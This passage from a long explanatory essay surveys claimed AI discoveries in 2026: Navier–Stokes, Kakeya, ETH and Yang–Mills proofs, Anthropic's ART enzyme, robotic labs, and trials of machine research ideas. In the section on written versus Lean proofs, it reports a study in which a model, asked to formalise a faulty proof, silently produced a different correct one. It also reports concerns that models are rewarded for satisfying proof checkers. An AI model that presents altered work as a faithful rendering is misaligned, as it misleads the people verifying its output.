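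Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress in the preceding week and then used the same method to solve the full problem. He argues that almost nobody else was trying the forced route, and that a model would not arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied that the pair's work had influenced the result. According to Howlett, Bubeck said OpenAI used none of the pair's prompts, models or proofs.

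Both sides agree that the rumour came before OpenAI's effort. OpenAI acknowledges that the rumour prompted its work, but says staff only later realised it concerned Alpöge and Buckmaster. The company also recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem. OpenAI's Euler proof differs from theirs in using no force, but its Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's. This similarity is weak evidence of copying, because two of the four official versions of the Navier–Stokes problem allow a force, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been developing the forced approach for years before either group used it.

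It is harder to settle whether the pair's drafts reached the model through training, and only OpenAI has the records that could answer the question. The pair had used OpenAI's products throughout the project. OpenAI says that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. The company thinks it unlikely that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but cannot rule it out. Buckmaster says he does not know whether OpenAI used their data. If it did, the result might involve the "subconscious plagiarism" that Aletheia's developers warned of.

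### The written proof and the Lean proof

OpenAI published two versions of its argument, a text for people to read and a Lean file for a computer to check. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that Lean had not verified the text, although many readers assumed it had.

The researchers begin with a small example. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. This polynomial is never negative when x is at least −1, because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1) and neither factor is negative for such x. They wrote a faulty proof of this fact using the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) = 1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to turn their argument into Lean code that compiles. The model returned a correct proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted it. A user who checked only whether Lean accepted the code would conclude that the faulty proof was sound.

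Something similar happened in the Navier–Stokes proof. One step concerns an operation N, which measures how fast a function changes in a fixed direction, and its reverse, N⁻¹. The proof needs to limit the size of N⁻¹F and its derivatives, given limits on F. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest value reached by a function G or any of its derivatives up to order r. The two versions then state

- on paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
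- in Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where C and K are numbers that depend on m but not on F. To limit the size of N⁻¹F itself, where m = 0, the paper needs limits on four derivatives of F and the Lean version needs five. Both arguments split F into waves and add up their contributions. The paper uses a sum whose terms shrink like the third power of the frequency. The terms in the Lean version shrink like the fourth power, and this faster decrease costs one more derivative. The Lean statement is weaker because it requires more information about F to reach the same conclusion.

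Bastounis and colleagues found a larger difference in a later step, where both the bound and the argument for it change. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

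The finding therefore gives no reason to doubt the singularity itself, but it means that Lean's guarantee does not cover the 166 pages, which people would naturally read to learn why the singularity occurs. Those pages could contain a false step even though the theorem is true, so mathematicians have to referee them as they would any other text.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. So no procedure can translate every possible text faithfully, but experts can still compare a particular text with its Lean version line by line.

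Gamburd reports that, within a week of OpenAI's announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute said it was contemplating the news that the problem had "apparently been settled". OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

### The 722 manuscripts

The 6 October collection was much broader. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* describes it as the first of two batches of results OpenAI released that month. It contains 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, which came from about 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, OpenAI's model produced a claimed solution to about 9% of the problems. That rate also depends on how the problems were selected.

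About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. The rest depend on written arguments that specialists have to check. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and revised 14, together about 2% of the collection. Specialists could read only a small part of the collection in that time, so the true error rate could be considerably higher, especially among results without a Lean proof.

Outsiders can run Lean on a published file, but they cannot repeat the search that produced it. They have no access to the model, and OpenAI changed it partway through the Navier–Stokes run. Cost is another obstacle. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof in the "millions of dollars". The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried in that effort, including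 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. That would pay for 50,000 attempts with the $300 budget that Adamczewski and Bloom set in their test of open Erdős problems.

As a result, nobody else can measure how often such a search succeeds or how far success depends on prompts and human steering.

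### Kakeya and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

OpenAI made three main claims in its announcement of 26 October. First, it said it had proved the Kakeya conjecture in every number of dimensions. The conjecture stems from a question Sōichi Kakeya asked in 1917 about how small an area a needle can sweep out while turning to point in every direction. For an infinitely thin needle, the area can be as small as one likes. The conjecture says that a set containing a needle in every direction must still be large in another sense, in that it must have dimension n if it lies in n-dimensional space. Mathematicians proved the three-dimensional case in 2025.

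Enter.co also reports that the proof goes through a more general statement about waves, Sogge's local smoothing conjecture, which would imply the Kakeya conjecture. OpenAI released the proof at once, and at the end of October experts were only beginning to work out what it meant.

The second claim concerns 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. The input is a logical formula such as

(x or y or not z) and (not x or z or w),

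and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices to try. Faster methods exist, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis says that in the worst case the time must still grow exponentially with n. It would be false if some method needed, for example, only about 2 to the power √n steps. For 100 variables that would mean about a thousand steps, where trying every choice takes about 10³⁰. Hundreds of papers assume the hypothesis in order to show that other problems have no fast solution.

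OpenAI says that on 16 October its model found a subexponential-time method, and that Lean verified it the next day. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, checked the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound than the one in OpenAI's paper. The weaker bound would still refute the hypothesis. Szeider did not judge the proof itself.

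He also calculated that the new method would save no time on inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, because it tries every possibility for them. No computer could store a larger input, since the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The discovery would change what computer scientists believe about hard problems without speeding up any calculation in practice. It also would not settle whether P equals NP, because the method is still too slow to count as efficient under the definition used in that question.

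Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked OpenAI for all its raw data, which the company agreed to publish. They also warned that their participation does not certify the result. On 7 November experts had still not given a verdict, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026). Anthropic has also announced a disproof, which makes the conclusion more credible if the two companies' models found their proofs separately.

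The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that the three reviewers reacted differently. Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, felt vindicated. Impagliazzo would have preferred a person to find the proof and explain the thinking behind it.

### Yang–Mills theory

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. Its predictions match experiments extremely well, but the calculations rely on approximations. The Millennium problem asks mathematicians to prove that the theory exists, meaning that an exact mathematical object with the required properties underlies the calculations. It also asks them to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that it contains no massless particles. OpenAI claimed a proof of existence but not of the mass gap.

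OpenAI first gave the material to a committee of five physicists chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* on 3 November that they were checking whether the definitions in the Lean proof matched the standard ones. A week later they said they were satisfied and released the Lean code, which is about a million lines long. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

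In their fourth statement, on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues described two faults. First, the formal theorem that OpenAI originally offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Lean had still accepted its proof, and only people who knew the physics could see the gap, so the committee devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. Second, OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests.

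Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, raises a more basic objection in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. He points out that the official problem excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" proofs unless other methods establish properties of the result, such as the mass gap. A compactness argument builds a sequence of approximations and shows that some selection of them approaches a limit, but it may establish little about that limit. In the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, for example, some selections approach 0 and others approach 1. Woit argues that OpenAI's proof is of this kind and that the company's claim to have solved part of the Millennium problem is misleading.

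Douglas and colleagues do not discuss Woit's objection in their statement of 25 November. They tested whether the theory is Yang–Mills theory, while Woit questions whether the proof establishes enough about it to satisfy the official rules. Arthur Jaffe, who wrote those rules with Edward Witten, sits on the committee. This suggests that its members knew of the exclusion, but it does not answer the objection. Until someone answers it, it is safer to say that OpenAI has a formally verified construction of Yang–Mills theory than that it has solved half of the prize problem.

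Witten called the proof a "very important milestone" in Mint's report, but he doubts that it will change how physicists work. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten credits the system with an enormous amount of difficult work, but he thinks ten people like Balaban could have finished the job by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable starting point for proving the mass gap and guesses that such a proof is far off.

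OpenAI also claimed to have proved the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, and of a "unified completion" of the Standard Model of particle physics. These claims are less well supported. The committee released the material on 25 November and marked it as unassessed. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit calls the committee's first notes on it highly incomplete. He objects that the "completion" has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their masses.

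The month of secrecy was controversial. Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* reports that a group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI called for immediate release. The committee replied that its discovery of the weak theorem showed the value of checking before publication. But OpenAI had already publicised the claim, so for two weeks outsiders could read the announcement without seeing any of the evidence.

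### Whether a proof that nobody understands is knowledge

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published the declaration "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Within a week it had more than 7,000 signatures. The signatories acknowledge that language models now solve important open problems and do not reject AI, but they object to companies using such problems as a contest between models. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* quotes their view that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

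The Chinese business outlet Yicai sets out the argument in more detail in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026). Famous problems serve as landmarks because solving them has usually required a new idea. Mathematicians then spend years presenting, discussing and simplifying that idea until students can learn it. The number of solved problems used to be a fair measure of this progress, but once companies optimise for that number, it can rise without any gain in understanding.

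The signatories also say that hurried announcements leave no time to identify what is new in a proof or to cite earlier work. The missing credit in the Yang–Mills material, which became known two months later, fits this complaint. They worry too that students, who develop their abilities by working on problems, may lose that training if machines solve the problems first.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that standards of understanding change. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, already fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Mathematicians may likewise need to work together to understand an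 AI proof.

The comparison is useful but incomplete. Each part of the classification had an author who understood it. Gamburd argues that this was true even of earlier computer proofs. In Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, for example, people had devised the strategy and could explain it. But shortly after OpenAI's announcement, nobody had publicly said that they had read the whole Navier–Stokes proof.

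The Navier–Stokes theorem meets all three conditions for new knowledge. Lean's check gives mathematicians better grounds for believing it than they have for most published theorems, and they can use it in further proofs. But they lack an explanation of why it is true, which would help people adapt the method to other problems. Gamburd cites Henri Poincaré, who held that understanding a theory requires knowing the reasons for choosing the route to it, as well as knowing that no obstacle blocks that route.

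AI assistance does not by itself prevent this kind of understanding. Buckmaster explained the main ideas of his and Alpöge's proof to Terence Tao in half an hour by phone, although language models had done much of the work. OpenAI's 166 pages may also become clear with time. A later section covers the tests that Timothy Gowers and Peter Sarnak have proposed for judging the ideas in such proofs. Gamburd is more worried about future proofs that no one could follow in a lifetime. He expects them because training rewards a model for satisfying the proof checker, whether or not people can read the result. Developers could also try to reward clarity, but no program can yet score it as reliably as Lean checks correctness.

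## Discoveries tested in the laboratory and the archive

### The closed loop, from Adam to Eve

A claim about yeast or a virus, unlike a proof, remains a guess until someone tests it by measurement. Robot scientists such as Adam repeatedly form a hypothesis, run an experiment, measure the result and revise the hypothesis, a cycle that *Genesis* (2024), a paper from King's group, calls a "closed loop".

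Adam, whose results the group published in 2009, applied this loop to "orphan" enzymes in baker's yeast. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. Biologists call it an orphan if they know the reaction takes place but not which gene makes the enzyme. If gene G makes the enzyme for one step in producing a nutrient, a yeast strain without G should grow poorly until the robot adds that nutrient. If the strain grows normally without the nutrient, G becomes a less likely candidate and the program tries another gene.

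Adam thus filled gaps in a map of yeast chemistry that people had already made. Its successor, Eve, looks for drugs. According to *Genesis*, Eve's most significant discovery is that triclosan, an antimicrobial ingredient in some toothpastes, blocks an enzyme in malaria parasites, including a drug-resistant form of the enzyme.

In 2026 the group, now at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, reported a more flexible system. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, identifies the robot as Eve, updated with large language models and automated reasoning. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in the research paper, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*.

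The system started from about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast. A program that uses formal logic, not a language model, searched the facts for patterns and linked those patterns to measured levels of amino acids. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, including one that cells with less arginine resist caffeine better. A language model then turned selected hypotheses into experimental plans. Robots grew yeast with a harmful substance, with an amino acid, and with both. They also tested a second amino acid as a control, because an effect that any amino acid produces would not support the hypothesis.

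The clearest result was an interaction between caffeine and arginine. Caffeine alone reduced growth by 53%, and arginine alone did little harm. In cells exposed to caffeine, however, each unit of arginine concentration cut growth by 19% beyond what the separate effects would predict. The control had a smaller effect. Brunnsåker and colleagues describe the interaction as previously uncharacterised and suggest that both substances act on the same regulator of cell growth.

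Most of the predictions did worse. The paper lists nine hypotheses, eight tested in new experiments and one against existing data. For three of them, growth changed in the predicted direction and the control indicated a specific effect. Of those three, only the caffeine case also showed the predicted rise in the amount of the added substance inside the cells.

The system's second round began after a prediction failed. Glutamate was expected to make yeast more sensitive to formic acid, but the cells grew better. The program then searched the measurements for the substances that best predicted growth under formic acid and selected aminoadipate, the highest-ranked one the laboratory had in stock. In the next experiment, aminoadipate partly protected the cells, an effect the researchers say nobody had shown before. This evidence is weaker than the caffeine result because aminoadipate and formic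 acid are each highly toxic alone. If each nearly stops growth, the two together cannot do twice the damage, and the shortfall can look like protection.

People prepared solutions, sometimes moved plates between machines, transferred files and reviewed the proposed experiments for safety. They had also decided what kinds of hypothesis the system could consider. The researchers say it needed no intellectual input within those limits, which makes this one of the strongest cases for autonomy so far. But the findings are modest, and the language models had a limited part in them. Brunnsåker and colleagues note that fixed rules could have replaced the models in some steps, and that the models mixed up directions and conditions when a hypothesis combined several factors.

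### The enzyme system that Anthropic announced

Anthropic made a far more prominent claim on 23 September 2026, when its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* reported that Claude models had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses, and scientists have turned it into a tool for editing genes. Biologists first noticed it as an odd series of repeats in bacterial DNA.

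The company's scientists asked Claude to search DNA databases for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes how they examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes, narrowed them to about 3,500 candidate systems and wrote detailed reports on 20. The run used about 210 million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what OpenAI's agents used on the Navier–Stokes problem.

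One agent found a long series of evenly spaced repeats while reading the raw DNA beside the gene for an enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Each unit is about 200 DNA letters long, and a gene for an unknown protein lies nearby. Anthropic named the combination ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase.

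In the technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why this differs from an ordinary database search. Standard software sorts sequences by features specified in advance, so it misses oddities that nobody has specified. Biologists therefore inspect the results by eye, which they cannot do for billions of sequences. Yoon and colleagues report, based on the session records, that Claude recognised the repeats by examining the DNA directly. If so, the machine chose what was worth noticing, which people had done in nearly all the mathematical cases.

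The laboratory evidence is weaker than the announcement might suggest. During infection, the repeats produce separate short RNA molecules, so the array is active in some way. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) attributes this result to laboratory tests by Anthropic's scientists. Yet The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, relaying The New York Times, mentions data from a 2022 experiment that the AI reportedly found by itself. At least part of the evidence may therefore come from reanalysing old measurements.

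Nobody knows what ART does, and no experiment has shown that it can edit genes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the finding "preliminary" but said it might be a new gene-editing mechanism. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results don't demonstrate gene editing or explain how the system works, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

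| Step | People | The AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Asked for interesting new reverse transcriptases | Decided which candidates deserved attention |
| Finding the method | Chose the approach and set up the agents | Decided how to examine particular candidates |
| Carrying it out | Supplied the databases, which other scientists had built | Searched the data and noticed the repeats |
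| Checking | Did all the laboratory work | Measured the repeats and searched the literature |
| Interpreting | Are still trying to establish the function | Pointed out the likeness to CRISPR |

### Whether somebody had already found it

Parts of ART had already been published. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* cites a 2021 paper in the Journal of Virology that described the enzyme in a giant virus called MarsHill, along with a stretch of noncoding DNA beside it. Anthropic acknowledges the earlier work on the enzyme but claims that Claude recognised the repeats and connected them with the enzyme and the neighbouring gene. Amodei also said that a Stanford University team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

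A more serious challenge came within days from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, who said that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years. By his account, he found the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using the same 2022 data. None of this had been published, but he had used Claude throughout his doctoral research and uploaded drafts of his dissertation and manuscripts to it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) likewise reports that his team had been sharing its research with the model.

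Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team has no access to them. Mestre does not allege deliberate copying and says he cannot show that his drafts influenced the result. Recul reports that he thinks the search probably relied more on existing knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" implies. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

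The possible leak resembles the dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof, and here too the company holds the relevant records. The session records count in Anthropic's favour, since they show an agent working from the DNA itself. But they cannot fully rule out earlier influence, because a model that had absorbed a description of the pattern might recognise its importance sooner.

If Mestre's group already knew of ART, Claude's finding was a rediscovery, even if the model had never processed any of his work. An agent's literature search cannot find unpublished results. The finding would be P-creative in Boden's terms, though still useful to biologists who had no access to an unpublished dissertation. Outsiders cannot judge whether it was a rediscovery until they can compare Mestre's drafts with Anthropic's paper.

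### New compounds and new materials

Chemists can at least test what a machine proposes by trying to make it. In November 2026 Google DeepMind and Molecule.one, a Polish company, announced a new way to make organic compounds, developed and tested in 31 days. They combined Google's Gemini 4 Argon model with Maria, the software that runs Molecule.one's robotic laboratory. Inc. Russia reports that the scientists let the system choose a promising direction instead of giving it a set experiment.

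The system chose a reaction that removes a nitrogen atom from a molecule and joins carbon atoms directly to each other. Drug developers need such carbon–carbon bonds, but making them often takes several separate steps. The system proposed making them in a single vessel and planned 384 experiments in half an hour.

Most of the first reactions failed to give the intended product. Chemists found that some of the starting materials were incompatible and helped the system correct the conditions. The project eventually produced 52 compounds. The system had chosen the direction and drawn up the plan, but people diagnosed the problem. Because the system was not tested without their help, nobody can tell whether it would have recovered alone.

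Of the 52 compounds, 39 had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. This is weak evidence that they are new, because catalogues list compounds for sale, and chemists may have made a compound and described it in a journal or patent without anyone selling it. Searching the databases that index those publications would be a stronger test.

A new compound may add little to knowledge. Chemists have made only a tiny fraction of the possible molecules, so applying a known reaction to an unusual starting material can easily produce a new one. The claim about the reaction is therefore more interesting. Its reagent reportedly costs less than a tenth as much as a specialised alternative. That is a practical advance if it holds up, though the alternative suggests that chemists could already do something similar.

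A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, shows how a novelty check can fail. In November 2023 its developers reported in Nature that it had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted in 17 days. The targets came mainly from computer predictions. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software compared each product's X-ray pattern with the one expected for the target.

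In 2024 a group including the chemists Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University examined the published data and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The predictions gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in many real solids two elements share the same positions at random. Such a disordered solid can produce an X-ray pattern very similar to the predicted ordered one's, and the software had not reliably distinguished them. The group judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

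A-Lab's robots worked and made real substances, but the laboratory made errors in identifying them. This undermined its claim that the substances were new, because a laboratory that misidentifies a substance will compare it with the wrong entries in the literature. Lean would reject a proof with a comparable gap, but no equally strict program exists for identifying a substance from its X-ray pattern.

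### Drug hypotheses from the AI co-scientist and Robin

On 19 May 2026 Nature published papers on two systems that propose treatments for disease. AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026) describes Google's AI co-scientist as a tournament in which the system generates hypotheses, criticises them and refines the most successful. The system's developers report that laboratory tests on cells supported hypotheses it generated, including ideas for treating cancer.

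The second system, Robin, comes from the research organisation FutureHouse. It proposed ripasudil, an existing drug for glaucoma, as a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. After a laboratory test on cells, Robin proposed a further experiment to measure which genes the drug switched on, and it used the results to suggest how the drug might work. People did the laboratory work, but Robin's developers say the system produced every hypothesis and data figure in the main text of their paper.

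Results in cultured cells do not establish that a treatment works in patients. Clinical Laboratory International reports that Robin's developers treat its outputs as hypotheses that still need the usual animal and clinical studies. It also summarises a commentary by Elemento, who observes that the confirmed hypotheses in both papers largely recombine facts already in the literature, such as drug effects and biological pathways.

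This objection narrows the claim but does not refute it. Nobody may have known that a particular glaucoma drug could help against another eye disease, and finding out would matter a great deal to patients. People also find many new uses for old drugs by recombining known facts. But a system that connects published facts depends on people to establish them first, and its success is little evidence of how it would do where almost nothing has been published.

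### A sketchbook and a theory of gravity

Historians can test some claims without a laboratory. The Beinecke Library at Yale University holds an unsigned sketchbook from 1808 with views of the route from Montreal to Fort William, a trading post on Lake Superior. So many people travelled this route that it was little help in identifying the artist. Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, asked GPT-6.2 Astra who drew the sketches.

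After 22 minutes the model named a French aristocrat, the vicomte de Chabot. Inc. Russia reports that a key clue was a footnote in a 2014 dissertation on refugees from the French Revolution, which led to archival papers that historians of Canada hardly knew. Humphries requested the documents himself. They included a 162-page travel diary, whose entry for 18 June 1808 describes de Chabot drawing Fort St. Joseph. The sketchbook contains that drawing. According to IO+, Humphries also compared the handwriting. Another model, Claude Fable 5.2, named the same man but did not find the diary.

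The diary entry is strong evidence because few travellers can have drawn that fort that summer and left a diary in matching handwriting. The result is small, but it meets the conditions for new knowledge better than ART does, since the artist's identity had been a mystery for two centuries and a document now settles it. Humphries chose the question and made the decisive check, while the model supplied the answer and the trail to it. As with other case reports, nobody has said how many unsigned works models have failed to attribute or have attributed wrongly.

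There is no such document for a physics preprint from the same autumn. On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page proposal for a theory of quantum gravity, which would describe gravity by the rules that govern atoms and particles. He had worked on it extensively with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens and computing power that OpenAI provided.

Standard attempts to combine gravity with quantum theory give infinite answers to some questions. IO+ reports a claim that Chandrasekaran's theory, which covers only space without matter, gives finite ones. The theory also reproduces the known formula for black hole entropy, including an accepted correction, and yields Einstein's equations at low energies.

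Any acceptable theory must pass these tests, so failing them would have ruled out the proposal, but passing them is much weaker evidence in its favor. Chandrasekaran and the model knew the right answers in advance, and rival theories of quantum gravity also reproduce the black-hole formula. A new prediction that an experiment could test would be stronger evidence, but the effects of quantum gravity are far too small for current instruments to detect. No one has reported a Lean proof that the calculations are finite, either.

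Other physicists had had only days to read the paper when the first reactions appeared. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the perseverance behind it. Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist who works on gravity, pointed to problems that the AI had introduced, and Woit dismissed the preprint as a publicity stunt. However much of it the model wrote, the theory is a hypothesis until specialists have worked through the argument.

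### Who counts as the discoverer

The Anthropic case revived an old objection that discoveries belong to groups of people and that a machine is one of their instruments. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* contrasts the companies' picture of AI as a discoverer with how science usually proceeds, through collaboration and a growing stock of tools. It cites a biologist whose widely shared post argued that finding strange genes next to repeats is often the easy part. Similarly, Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts", and noted that four of the six people who signed the ART paper are senior molecular biologists.

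In *Research with AI Agents*, Lotz and Wenzel (2026) take a similar position on research in general. They regard agents as tools, and people as the responsible authors who decide what to delegate and how to review the results.

Ievgeniia Tiukova, who worked on the Chalmers system, rejects the comparison with a tool, telling Wik that the AI scientist "actively generates new scientific knowledge" and does more than support human decisions. A microscope enlarges whatever a biologist puts under it, whereas the Chalmers program selected hypotheses and, after one failed, derived another from the data. Claude picked out a pattern that nobody had told it to look for. A human assistant who did either would normally get some of the credit.

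Collaboration alone doesn't rule out a machine as a discoverer, because human discoverers also depend on instruments, colleagues and earlier work. Historians still ask which person had the idea. They can ask the same about an AI agent, and records of its work can help answer the question.

The argument is much stronger when it concerns responsibility. If the ART paper turns out to be wrong, or to have overlooked Mestre's work, its six human authors will have to answer for it. Claude cannot retract a paper or lose a reputation. But people can be responsible for a paper without having had its main idea, as when a laboratory head signs a paper based on a student's idea. So Lotz and Wenzel can be right that people remain the responsible authors, and Tiukova can also be right that the machine found something.

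King expects AI scientists to become partners of human scientists, but says people remain essential for setting priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and overseeing the ethics of research. In biology, much of the human work also comes after the machine has found something. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London accepts that an agent used its own judgement about what mattered in the DNA data, but Recul quotes his view that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. For ART, biologists still have to find out whether the enzyme is active, whether it uses the short RNAs and what the virus gains from them.

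## Experiments on whether machine ideas are original

Controlled experiments can compare machine ideas directly with people's, because the researchers set the task and choose the judges.

### Blind ratings of research ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared a language model's research ideas with those of 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. All the ideas were about prompting, which means improving a model's answers by changing its instructions. Each researcher chose one of seven topics, such as coding or factual accuracy, and had ten days to write a project proposal. The team paired each human proposal with one on the same topic from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024.

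The agent searched for related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic and removed near-duplicates, which left about 200. It expanded these into full proposals, compared them in pairs over five rounds and selected the ones that won most often. In a separate condition, one of the researchers picked the best of the agent's proposals by hand.

A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style to hide whether a human or a machine wrote it. In a small check, experts who tried to tell them apart were right half the time, no better than guessing. Next, 79 researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing their source. On a scale from 1 to 10 for novelty, the machine's proposals averaged 5.64, the hand-picked machine proposals 5.81, and the human ones 4.84. The machine's lead remained when the team counted each idea once, and when it compared scores given by the same reviewer.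 Machine proposals scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers in this contest probably did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the participants ranked what they submitted in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The study therefore compared a machine's pick from about 200 ideas with one fairly ordinary idea from each researcher. Reviewers also often disagreed. When half of them picked the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed only 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance and 66% among reviewers of finished papers at a major AI conference.

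### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

A year later the same team tested whether the ratings had predicted good research. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one randomly assigned idea, 24 from the machine and 19 from people. The researchers could adjust details such as the choice of dataset but had to keep the proposed method. They each spent an average of 103 hours and wrote a short paper. A panel of 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing the source of the ideas.

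| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the machine's ideas fell by one to two points on every measure, significantly more than scores for the human ideas. The ranking also reversed, but with only 43 projects, the human lead after execution could be due to chance. The lead becomes significant on most measures, though not on novelty, if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation. That calculation overstates the evidence because reviews of the same project are not independent.

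Before the experiments, reviewers had to guess whether a method would work, and afterwards they could read the results. This explains why effectiveness scores fell but not why novelty scores did, since a method can be new whether or not it works. Novelty scores may have fallen because reviewers found earlier work easier to recognise in a full paper, or because disappointing results lowered their opinion of everything else. Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, so a high rating for an untested idea is poor evidence that it will lead to good research.

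Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more than two years old by late 2026, so these two results may not hold for current models. Unlike these trials, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the whole range of machine ideas with the range found in published papers. Ratings of single ideas don't measure that range. An agent whose 4,000 ideas shrink to 200 once repeats are removed may produce some good proposals and still explore very little of a field. The paper also cites evidence that machine-written reviews focus less on novelty than expert reviews do, so anyone repeating the trials would still need human judges.

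### Proposals that reuse published methods

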